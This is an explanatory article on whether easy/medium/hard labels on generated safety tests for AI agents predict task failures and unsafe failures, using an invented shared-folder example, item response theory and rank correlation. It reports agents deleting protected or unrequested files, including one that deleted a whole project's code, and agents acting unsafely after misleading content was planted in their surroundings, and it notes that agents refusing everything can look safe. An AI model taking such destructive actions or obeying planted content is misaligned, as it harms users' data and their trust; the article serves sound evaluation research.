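# Do difficulty labels on generated safety tests predict agent failures?

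## Generated safety tests, difficulty labels and two kinds of failure

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as read files, send email, run programs and browse websites. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, divide an agent into four parts: the model that reasons and plans, the channels through which it receives information, the tools it acts with, and a memory that carries over from step to step. The harness is an ordinary program around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

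In a safety test, an agent works in a sealed-off copy of a computer system where it has an opportunity to do harm, and the test records whether the agent takes it. Developers now often generate such tests in bulk and label each one easy, medium or hard. The designer, or the program that generates the tests, assigns this difficulty label before anyone has seen an agent's result. Whether the labels predict how often agents fail is an open question for most suites, and it is hard to settle because both "difficulty" and "fail" have more than one meaning.

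### Why developers generate tests

Writing tests by hand is slow. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at five hand-made test suites for agents that do machine-learning research and found between 7 and 75 tasks in each. Their generator builds each task from a short settings file and can in principle produce about 100 billion. Two problems they describe with fixed tests also affect safety tests. The tests leak into the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and once all agents pass a test or all fail it, it cannot be used to compare them.

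Safety adds another reason to generate tests, because unsafe behaviour can depend on small details. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, note that one ambiguous setting in a tool can make an agent go ahead instead of asking for confirmation. They had a language model list possible chains of tool calls and then invent users and situations for each chain, producing 500 tests. They also gave the agents safety rules distilled from existing suites, but more than 20% of the new tests still ended unsafely. The agents in the main experiment ran on small, cheap models and another model judged the outcomes, so the exact share matters less than how much the older suites had missed.

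A generator is a program or language model that produces many tests from templates, parameters or instructions. A template is the fixed pattern behind a family of similar tests. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for whole environments, code is easier to control and check, while learned models cover a wider range. In practice, people mix methods. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), human experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of sixteen types of risk. A language model expanded each set of seven into 100 candidates, and automatic scoring cut those to 60. With the originals, that made 67 tests per type, or 1,072 in total.

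### The parts of a test

Zhang and colleagues treat an environment as a set of executable rules: which actions exist, how each one changes the state of things, and what the agent gets to see afterwards. A task inside it is a tuple (g, c, ρ₀, v), for the goal, the constraints, the starting conditions and the verifier. Jia and colleagues split a test along slightly different lines and add a component that applies pressure, a simulated user who pushes the agent to cut corners. For a safety test it is convenient to name five parts:

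- The instruction is what the user asks for.
- The environment is the files, accounts or web pages the agent works among.
- The tools are the actions open to it.
- The hazard is whatever makes a harmful action possible or tempting, such as a file that must survive or a summary that is false.
- The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether a run passed.

A good verifier checks the outcome rather than relying on the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

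### An invented example: the shared folder

In an invented test, an office agent is told to tidy a shared folder by moving finished documents to an archive and deleting duplicates. It can list, open, move and delete files. The hazard is that a few files that look like duplicates are protected, because the legal department needs every copy. After the run, the verifier makes two separate checks. The first is whether the finished documents are in the archive and the true duplicates are gone. The second is whether all the protected files are still there, with their contents unchanged.

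The scenario is realistic. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% were deletions. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

Suppose the generator can vary three settings: the number of files, how plainly the test states the protection, and whether the user mentions a meeting in ten minutes. It labels a test "easy" if no setting is at its harder value, "medium" if one is, and "hard" if two or three are.

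| Files | Where the protection is stated | Time pressure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in the instruction | none | easy |
| 200 | in the instruction | none | medium |
| 20 | in a note inside the folder | none | medium |
| 20 | in the instruction | meeting in ten minutes | medium |
| 200 | in a note inside the folder | none | hard |
| 200 | in the instruction | meeting in ten minutes | hard |
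| 20 | in a note inside the folder | meeting in ten minutes | hard |
| 200 | in a note inside the folder | meeting in ten minutes | hard |

Changing the file names and the company can turn each row into any number of tests. The labelling rule is a reasonable-looking guess. It gives 180 extra files the same weight as a warning moved out of sight, and no agent has yet run any of these tests.

### Task failure and unsafe failure

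An agent in the folder can fail in two ways. Task failure means it does not complete the user's request. Unsafe failure means it does something that counts as harmful or forbidden in the test, which here is deleting or altering a protected file.

An agent can complete its task and still cause harm, or fail the task without causing any. One agent archives every finished document and clears every duplicate, but deletes a protected contract along the way. Another opens the folder, reads thirty file names, loses track and stops before doing anything useful or harmful.

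The first pattern is common. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built by hand 45 desktop tasks that are probably the closest real counterpart to the folder test. The instructions are harmless, but the surroundings contain something the agent must leave alone. In one task, the user wants YouTube entries cleared from a browsing history that also holds other entries. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 62.2% of the tasks safely. In the other 37.8%, it reached the goal but broke a safety condition on the way. The researchers had picked only tasks whose original versions the agent could complete, so lack of skill is a poor explanation.

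Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *AgentS4D*, with misleading content planted in the agent's surroundings as an attack. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, and in 4,344 of those the agent still delivered the work.

Ranking agents by task failure can give the opposite order from ranking them by unrequested deletions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for two agents on the same file-handling tasks. Claude Code failed the task in 2% of runs but deleted files nobody had asked it to delete in 12%. A Qwen model in a harness called Agno failed the task in 90% of runs and made unrequested deletions in 6%. The deletion figures come from comparing the files before and after each run. The task figures are less certain because they rely on a judge model that agreed with human annotators in 72% of a sample.

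A low rate of unsafe failure may just mean that an agent gets little done. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in simulated business software, the model that obeyed prohibitions most often (in 95.2% of the tests that had any) ranked 14th overall of 16 models. Li and colleagues found that 24 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks measure only safety, so they cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this by pairing each risky test with a harmless counterpart and excluding the pair if the agent fails the harmless test. Even then, a "safe" result can mean either that the agent finished the work or that it stopped when permitted to.

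Tests that record only task success have the opposite problem, because they don't separate minor failures from serious ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) observes that a coding agent gets the same failing score whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes an entire branch of a project.

### Pass rates

The pass rate is the share of runs that the verifier accepts, so it depends on which check the verifier applies. For example, in 100 runs of the folder test, the agent might tidy the folder and keep the protected files in 70, tidy the folder but delete a protected file in 20, and give up without touching anything in 10. The pass rate would be 90% for the task, 80% for safety and 70% if the verifier requires both.

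Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so one attempt per test shows little. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. Repeated runs matter more for safety than for most tasks. An agent that leaves the protected files intact in 99% of independent runs has about a 63% chance of deleting at least one of them over a hundred runs.

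### Three things called difficulty

People use "difficulty" to mean the level someone requested, a countable property of the finished test, or how agents actually perform. These can differ for the same test. In the folder example, a developer asks a language model for a hard version, and the model returns a folder of 60 files with the warning in the first line of the instruction. The test is hard by the requested level but middling by the count of files and hidden warnings. It is easy by agents' performance, because hardly any of the ten agents that run it delete anything.

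**The requested level** is an input to the generator. In *AgentDrive* (2026), which generates driving scenarios, the words easy, medium and hard stand for numerical hints to a language model. The hint for "easy" is at least 4 seconds before a possible collision, and for "hard" it is at least 1.5 seconds. The resulting test may still not have the requested difficulty. In *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025), one model adjusts a test's settings so that another performs at a chosen level. This method outperformed the alternatives, but gaps remained between target and actual performance. On simulated customer service and spatial puzzles, the gaps were widest at the "trivial" level, apparently because those tasks are hard to make trivial.

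**Structural difficulty** is anything one can count in the finished test, such as steps, constraints or files. *RT-Safe* (2026) places agents in a simulated city where the three difficulty levels activate 60%, 80% and 100% of the pedestrians, moving objects and other actors. Each harder scene keeps everything from the easier one and adds to it. A harder scene is therefore more crowded, but that alone doesn't show that agents find it harder.

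**Empirical difficulty** is how hard the test proves to be for a stated set of agents. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines the difficulty of a problem q for a model S as

Difficulty(q; S) = Pr[S fails on q | q is valid].

The condition after the bar excludes failures on broken or ambiguous problems. The S matters just as much. On the same file-handling tasks from Do and colleagues, GPT-5 missed the goal in 8.5% of runs with one harness and in 72% with another. Item response theory models, a type of statistical model, can estimate difficulty and ability together from many agents' results. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does this with 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks.

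Human judgment is an unreliable substitute for those results. Labels from people mainly reflect what people find hard, according to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), and models have different strengths. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to designing tests for agents that work through a command line, reports that tasks thought to be hard often turn out to be easy when models try them, and vice versa. It also reports that agents reminded of how many minutes they had left began to act irrationally near the end. Similar time pressure in settings like the ten-minute meeting may make a test harder without making it a better test of the judgment in question.

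Empirical difficulty also has two measures, because each test has one failure rate for the task and another for safety. A difficulty label could predict either rate, both or neither.

### Rank correlation

To compare labels with results one needs a measure of how far two orderings agree. Rank correlation runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no consistent relation) to −1 (reversed). The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each value with its place in the order. When no two values tie, it is

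ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tests and d is the difference between a test's two places.

If agents fail the task in 5%, 20% and 40% of runs on an easy, a medium and a hard folder test (these numbers are also invented), the labels and results put the tests in the same order and ρ is 1. If the same agents delete protected files in 10%, 30% and 20% of runs, the medium and hard tests swap places. Two of the differences in place are then 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5. Real suites have hundreds of tests but only three labels, so many tests tie. Each tied test gets the average of the tied places, which changes the calculation.

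Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between failure rates. Across three increasing difficulty levels, failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% give a perfect correlation, and so do 5%, 50% and 95%. Labels can therefore rank tests correctly while giving almost no information about how much more often agents fail on the hard ones.

### What depends on the labels

A developer may report that an agent is safe "even on hard cases". That claim is useful if staying safe is harder in those cases. In the folder test, a case can be labeled "hard" because it has 200 files and a deadline, even when the instruction itself states the protection. An agent that does well there has shown that it can handle a long list under time pressure, but it may still miss a warning in a side note.

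A shared difficulty label also doesn't make failure rates comparable between suites. If an agent fails 10% of the hard tests in one suite and 30% in another, the difference may come from the hazards, the verifiers or just the rule for labelling tests "hard". Safety results generalize poorly between suites in any case. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four suites and measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.10, with no evidence of a shared order. Because the four suites target different risks, the low agreement can't be attributed to labels, but matching the labels would not have fixed it either.

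Jia and colleagues needed 25,728 runs to test twelve agents under two sets of instructions. A developer with less money will run only some of the tests, and the hard ones are the natural choice. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* gives this as a reason to want difficulty estimates early, since designers could then assemble a well-graded suite without first paying to run every test.

Choosing the wrong tests matters most when failures are rare. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), whose tasks involve producing written answers, documents and spreadsheets, agents deleted files in 0.12% of runs, though they were never asked to delete any. At that rate, a developer who makes 300 independent runs has about a 70% chance of seeing no deletions. Labels that identified the tests where deletions are more likely would be very useful to that developer. If the labels led the developer to tests where deletions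 are less likely, the chance of seeing none would be even higher.

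## How a generator sets a difficulty label

Whether a "hard" label helps a developer choose which tests to run depends on how the label was assigned. Some developers assign labels only after agents have run the tests, but labels set in advance usually come from one of three methods. A program can calculate the label from the generator's settings, a designer can grade the test on several scales and combine the grades, or someone can ask a language model for a hard test and label whatever it returns "hard".

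### A formula over the settings

The labelling rule for the folder test is a simple formula that counts how many of three settings are at their harder value. ERP-Bench, a suite of business-software tasks in *Anchor* (2026), likewise turns its generator's parameters into easy, medium and hard bands. *KAQG* (2025), which describes a generator of multiple-choice exam questions, has a more detailed version. It scores seven features of a question, such as the thinking skill required and the plausibility of the wrong answers, at 1, 2 or 3 and adds the scores:

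T = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇.

The total runs from 7 to 21, and very different questions can have the same total. A question with seven middling features scores 14, and so does one with three hard features, one middling one and three easy ones. A weighted version, T = w₁d₁ + … + w₇d₇, lets some features count for more than others, but a designer who picks the weights by judgment is still guessing how much each feature matters.

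Some generators use a single condition to set the difficulty label. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a template for one of the business systems is "hard" if it chains several dependent subtasks into one goal, while the other templates involve a single operation. Every test made from a template gets that template's label, whatever names and figures fill it. The researchers also gave agents no starting link in any task, so agents had to find the right page themselves. This made all the tasks harder but changed no labels, because the labels only compare templates within the suite.

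Anyone with the settings can reproduce a calculated label and check that the folder contains 200 files. But the formula can't show whether the settings make any difference to an agent. An agent that writes a short script to sort the folder may find 200 files no harder than 20. Settings can also interact. A warning in a side note might be easy to spot among 20 files but very easy to miss among 200, so a rule that gives one point for each setting would understate the difficulty of the two combined.

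*BenchAgents* (2024) reports a check of this kind for tests graded by number of constraints. GPT-4o met all the constraints less and less often as their number rose, at least in the groups with more than ten tests. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and only task failure.

### Levels on designed axes

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of language-model agents to build complete websites for testing agents that use a browser. The chain starts from a subject area and an overall difficulty level from 1 to 3. One model drafts a plan for the test with a grade from 1 to 3 on each of seven dimensions, and a second model revises the plan and checks the grades against a set of rules. Other agents then build the site, add realistic nuisances such as cookie notices, and confirm that the task can be solved.

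In one of the plans, a user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests in May. The date must fall in a cheaper price band and in the peak bloom of the white roses, preferably on a Saturday. The overall level is 3, based on these grades:

| Dimension | What it covers | In the wedding task | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump depth | page changes from start to finish | 8 page changes | 3 |
| Jump breadth | options to weigh on one page | 5 venues in the search results | 2 |
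| Page interaction | actions on one page | 4 form entries | 2 |
| Visual complexity | reliance on images | a colour-coded price calendar and a bloom chart | 3 |
| Information complexity | how hard the key facts are to find | price legends and a hidden service fee | 2 |
| Reasoning and calculation | steps of reasoning or arithmetic | overlapping dates, a Saturday, a total with the fee | 3 |
| Risk factor | danger of an irreversible action | a booking with a review step | 2 |

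A Level 1 task may have up to two dimensions at grade 2 and none at grade 3. Level 2 requires at least two dimensions at grade 2 and allows one at grade 3. Level 3 requires at least two at grade 3 and at least two at grade 2.

Under these rules, 1,092 of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades count as Level 3. A task with exactly two dimensions at grade 2 and the rest at grade 1 meets the rules for both Level 1 and Level 2, so its label depends on which level someone asked for. A task at grade 3 on all seven dimensions doesn't meet the rules for any level.

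The grades also describe the plan, which may differ from the finished test. In the first draft of the wedding plan, the model gave jump breadth a 1 because the lists had three to five items, although WebForge defines three to five options as grade 2. The second model corrected this. But after the grades are set, another agent adds pop-ups to the site, which count toward page interaction. Yuan and colleagues describe no stage that grades the finished site.

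The final check replays the planned solution in a browser and confirms that it reaches the right answer within 50 actions. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed. These tasks are solvable, but nobody has confirmed that their difficulty matches their grades. This gap is common. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for agents, concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established but that there is little research on measuring complexity.

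WebForge's overall levels track task success. Average accuracy across 14 model configurations fell from 73.9% at Level 1 to 54.8% at Level 2 and 28.1% at Level 3, and every configuration did worse at each higher level. The dimensions responsible are harder to identify because they tend to rise together. The rank correlations between pairs of dimensions have a mean absolute value of 0.495 and range from 0.262 to 0.754. The rules cause some of this correlation, since a Level 3 task has to be demanding in several ways at once.

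When Yuan and colleagues took away the agents' screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on tasks with the lowest grade for visual complexity and by 26.9 points on those with the highest, as one would expect. But the drop also grew from 3.7 to 23.4 points between the lowest and highest grades for reasoning and calculation, probably because the tasks with the hardest reasoning also tend to have charts. With grades this correlated, the accuracy figures can't establish their conclusion that each dimension contributes to difficulty independently.

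The risk factor is the most relevant dimension for a safety test. Its top grade is for irreversible actions with no obvious warning, and only 13 of the 934 tasks have it. At least 280 of the 293 Level 3 tasks are therefore "hard" without the top risk grade. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of the 13 tasks, but the sample is too small to conclude much. A developer can have WebForge set the risk factor to 3 for every task. However, scoring depends only on the agent's final answer, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent only if it changes that answer.

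### A level requested from a language model

The easiest way to set a difficulty label is to ask the generator for a given level of difficulty. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a system that writes English questions for school grades 1 to 12. Each request specifies a grade, a curriculum standard, a question format and a level (easy, medium or hard).

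The prompt includes a rubric for each school grade that explains the difficulty level. For example, a hard question must involve evaluating a point of view for third graders and combining several interpretations for twelfth graders. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the model also counts the mental steps: one for easy, two for medium and at least three for hard. It then reviews its draft as a hostile critic, and a separate model judges the result.

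In the final run of 9,074 questions, the judge accepted 97.9% of the easy questions and 97.4% of the hard ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues warn that "easy" and "hard" are only the labels they requested. The acceptance rates don't measure whether students would find the hard questions harder, and the researchers had no student answers with which to test this.

Another model re-examined 150 rejected fill-in-the-blank questions and flagged 36.7% as not matching the requested difficulty. Most of these were easier than their labels because a student could copy the answer from the passage or complete a familiar phrase, such as one beginning "badge of". The researchers attribute this to language models favouring common phrases, which often puts the blank where the missing word is predictable.

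The judge's decisions may also be unreliable. Three other models agreed with them only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.13 after the researchers adjusted for how rare rejections are. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

Generators seem to control difficulty better when a request specifies features of the question instead of a difficulty level. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of request. The first asked for a level, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 8, and the second specified features such as vocabulary, sentence length and reasoning complexity. A language model then judged which of two questions was harder. The score was 1 if the judgments always matched the intended order and −1 if they always reversed it. Requests for a level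 scored between 0.10 and 0.29, and requests that specified features scored between 0.28 and 0.52.

Models often failed to follow the specifications, though. GPT-5 met all of them in a single attempt only 2.5% of the time. A system that repeatedly checked and revised its questions met them all 92% of the time, despite running on a smaller model. The comparison is probably somewhat biased toward specified features, because Hwang and colleagues used the same kind of judge to choose the feature settings. They didn't give the questions to any test-takers.

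A model that can't recognize hard questions can't reliably check whether the questions it writes are hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort questions from a college-admissions test into easy, medium and hard, then compared their labels with the test's own. The best language model reached a weighted kappa of 0.578. All the language models struggled with the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rate most questions as easy, and they urge caution about generating questions to a target level. The same bias could affect safety tests if a strong model writes "hard" tests for weaker agents.

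### Item models, radicals and incidentals

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the terms educational testers use for test questions and their difficulty. An item is a single test question, and an item model is a template for items. Features that change an item's difficulty are called radicals, and features that should leave it unchanged are called incidentals. Isomorphs are items that differ only in incidentals, so a tester should be able to swap one for another.

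In the folder test, the designer intends the number of files, the location of the warning and the time pressure to be radicals, and the file names and the company to be incidentals. Two tests with 200 files and a warning in a side note would be isomorphs even if one were set in a law firm and the other in a bakery.

The designer intends some features to affect difficulty and others not to, but agents may respond differently. An agent might take more care with contracts in a law firm's folder, in which case the company affects difficulty and is an unintended radical. If agents get the same results with 20 files as with 200, the number of files is an incidental, and a difficulty label that counts it is partly noise.

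Sometimes the intended radicals, the item features meant to control difficulty, account for most of the difficulty. *Optimal designs for two-level main effects models on a restricted design region* (2018) describes memory tests in which a program builds each item from yes-or-no features, and difficulty depends mainly on how many features there are.

### The linear logistic test model

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer turned the idea of radicals into an equation, now known as the linear logistic test model. It builds on the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β on the same scale. The chance of failing an item is

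P(fail) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty and falls as ability rises. Fischer's addition was to make difficulty a weighted sum of design features. In the notation of Mislevy, Almond and colleagues (1999), in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment*, the difficulty of item j is

β_j = Y₁ⱼη₁ + Y₂ⱼη₂ + … + Y_Kjη_K,

where Y_kj is the extent to which item j has feature k, and η_k is how much that feature adds to difficulty. This looks like the weighted formula in *KAQG*, but testers estimate the weights from test-takers' answers.

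Fischer's equation implies that all isomorphs are equally difficult, which is rarely quite true. A later version therefore adds a residual for each item:

β_j = Y₁ⱼη₁ + … + Y_Kjη_K + ε_j.

The residual ε_j is how much harder or easier the item is than its features predict. In the model, residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of φ. In effect, φ measures how much isomorphs differ in difficulty.

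### An example with two features

Suppose difficulty in the folder test means how hard it is to avoid deleting a protected file, and only two features matter. Having 200 files instead of 20 adds 0.4, and putting the warning in a side note adds 1.2. For an agent with an ability of 2, the features alone predict these results (all the numbers are invented):

| Files | Where the protection is stated | Label under the earlier rule | Predicted difficulty | Predicted unsafe failures |
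|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in the instruction | easy | 0 | 12% |
| 200 | in the instruction | medium | 0.4 | 17% |
| 20 | in a side note | medium | 1.2 | 31% |
| 200 | in a side note | hard | 1.6 | 40% |

The label "medium" covers two quite different failure rates because the rule gives both features the same weight. Better weights would fix that, but the features would still leave some of the variation in failures unexplained.

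Even when the weights are exactly right, a test labelled "easy" can have a higher failure rate than one labelled "hard". Suppose the protected files in a hard test happen to have names like "signed original", which reveal the danger and make the residual −1.3. The test's actual difficulty is 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3, and the agent deletes a protected file in 15% of runs. In an easy test, the protected files have names like "copy of copy", which make the residual +1.1. That test's actual difficulty is 0 + 1.1 = 1.1, and the agent deletes a protected file in 29% of runs, almost twice the rate in the hard test.

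How often this happens depends on φ. If the four combinations of features are equally common, the predicted difficulties have a variance of 0.4. The features then explain a share of the total variance equal to 0.4 / (0.4 + φ²). The table gives that share for three values of φ, along with the chance that a randomly chosen test with both features really is harder than one with fewer:

| φ | Variance the features explain | Chance of being harder than a test with neither feature | Chance of being harder than a test with only the side note |
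|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.46 | 65% | 99% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 77% | 57% |

With a φ of 1.5, the label still helps somewhat to tell the extremes apart, but for neighbouring combinations it is little better than chance. Averages over many tests would still come out in the predicted order, so a developer who looked only at the average for each label could miss how unreliable the labels are for single tests.

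A developer can estimate φ by running agents on several isomorphs of each kind and measuring how much the results differ beyond chance. With only one test per label, the developer cannot separate the features' effect from that test's residual.

### How much design features explain in practice

Tests for people offer some evidence that designers can predict difficulty. Susan Embretson showed in 1998 that an item's design features can predict its difficulty, as Peh and colleagues note. Mislevy and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis of the reading section of the National Teacher Examination by Scheuneman, Gerritz and Embretson. It accounted for about 65% of the variance in difficulty using sentence complexity, the meaning of the content, and the thinking and knowledge that each task demanded.

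That is a good result, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and actual difficulty, but it leaves 35% of the variance unexplained (the middle row of the table). A model of this kind usually fits the items used to build it better than new ones, so its predictions for newly generated items would probably be somewhat worse.

There is less reason to expect 65% from the labels on generated agent tests, because the reading researchers could fit their features to test-takers' results, while the designer of a new agent test often has only a guess. Features that make a task hard for people may not affect an agent. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, found in about 700 simulated runs that a current model working alone neutralized many familiar ways of making a task hard. Each feature in a safety test also needs two weights, one for task failure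 and one for unsafe failure. For example, increasing the number of files from 20 to 200 could make it much harder for the agent to finish tidying the folder without affecting whether it deletes a protected file.

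## Estimating difficulty from models' responses

A developer who has results from several agents can use them to estimate how hard a test is instead of guessing. The simplest estimate is the failure rate, but that depends on the agents as well as the test. Suppose three weak agents delete protected files in 73% of runs of one folder test, and three strong agents delete them in 27% of runs of another. The first test may be harder, or the tests may be equally hard and the difference due to the agents.

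This problem arises whenever a developer adds tests to a suite over time and runs only the newest agents on them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* rejects average failure rates for a similar reason: a test's difficulty should depend on both how many models fail it and how capable those models are. It therefore uses 12 models of widely varying ability, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For agent tasks, it uses public results from 15 to 66 proprietary models.

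### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Item response theory (IRT) separates the agents' abilities from the tests' difficulties. Its simplest version is the Rasch model behind Fischer's equation, which gives the chance that an agent passes a test as

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the test's difficulty (the β of Fischer's equation). In the example above, both folder tests could have a difficulty of 0. Agents with ability −1 would then fail 73% of the time and agents with ability 1 would fail 27%, so the whole gap in failure rates would come from the agents' abilities.

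To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. It can compare two tests that different agents took only if other results link them, such as those of a few agents that took both. If every agent takes every test, the Rasch model ranks the tests in the same order as their failure rates do. The model is more useful than failure rates when some agents haven't taken some of the tests.

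The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to choose the zero themselves, often setting it at the average ability of the models they tested. A difficulty of 1 then means that an agent one unit above that average has an even chance of passing. The same test would get a different difficulty if researchers used a stronger group of models.

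The Rasch model assumes that all tests separate strong agents from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The new symbol, a, is the test's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability near b. The chance is still 50% when ability equals b.

With a discrimination of 2, the chance of passing rises from 12% for an agent one unit below the test's difficulty to 88% for an agent one unit above it. With a discrimination of 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%.

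### What ability means when the correct answer is safe behaviour

In a school test, a pass is a correct answer and ability is skill in the subject. A researcher who applies the same model to safety tests counts a safe result as a pass. In the folder test, θ measures how reliably an agent leaves protected files alone. On a test with a high b, even agents that are usually safe tend to delete something.

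The word "ability" can mislead, because an agent may be safe without being skilful. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A model can therefore get a high "safety ability" by knowing little biology, and the questions with the highest difficulty are probably the easiest biology questions.

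More of a tendency isn't always better, either. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless agent picks the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both fail. For cases like this they propose a curve with a peak:

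P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The slope is also adjusted for narrow ranges. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

The right curve for the folder test depends on the verifier. If the verifier checks only that the protected files survive, more caution always helps and the two-parameter model is reasonable. If the verifier also requires the agent to clear the duplicates, a very cautious agent fails because it deletes nothing. Two agents can then have the same failure rate for opposite reasons, and a change that makes the test harder for one may make it easier for the other.

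Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that information about tendencies slightly improves predictions of whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained programs to make these predictions and scored their accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding three tendencies to the skills each question requires raised the average score by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the training. On benchmarks included in the training, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero.

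A generator can also label a test with a range instead of a single level. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 8,376 multiple-choice items, each with a stored range on a scale from −3 to 3. GPT-5.1 then judged each item's range without seeing the stored one. The two ranges were identical for 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. The two models' labels roughly agree fairly well, but this provides no evidence about how tested models behave on the items.

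### Two tests that change places

When tests differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty can depend on the agent. In one invented version of the folder test, test A, a note in the folder lists the protected files, so agents nearly always pass if they read notes and nearly always fail if they skip them. In another invented version, test B, the only clues are vague file names, which give a careful agent only a small advantage.

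| Test | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance of a safe result at θ = −1 | Chance of a safe result at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Test A is harder for the weaker agent, which deletes a protected file in 88% of runs of A and 68% of runs of B. Test B is harder for the stronger agent, which deletes the file in 44% of runs of B and 12% of runs of A. A single difficulty label per test therefore can't rank the two tests correctly for both agents. The value of b ranks B as harder for every agent, which is wrong for the weaker one.

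The curves cross where the two chances are equal:

θ* = (a_A b_A − a_B b_B) / (a_A − a_B),

which here is −0.25 / 1.5, or about −0.17. Agents below that ability find A harder and agents above it find B harder. A developer who estimated difficulty from weak agents would therefore get the order wrong for the strong agents that the developer wants to release.

Crossing matters only if the curves cross within the ability range of real agents. If A had a discrimination of 1.1 and a difficulty of 0, and B had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1, the curves would cross at an ability of −10, far below that of any agent worth testing, so B would be the harder test in practice. A fixed order of difficulty is therefore reasonable for a suite whose tests have similar discriminations.

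### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Safety benchmarks appear to be far from that. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers 192 chat models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Most of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and another rewards truthful answers. The researchers collected one response from each model to each item, scored it with the benchmark's own method, and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark.

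The discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. But the Rasch model scored better on seven benchmarks by one standard measure that penalizes extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the two-parameter model adds hundreds of parameters to each fit. Spagliardi and colleagues also found unequal discriminations. In their six benchmarks, the standard deviation of the discriminations was between 46% and 97% of the mean.

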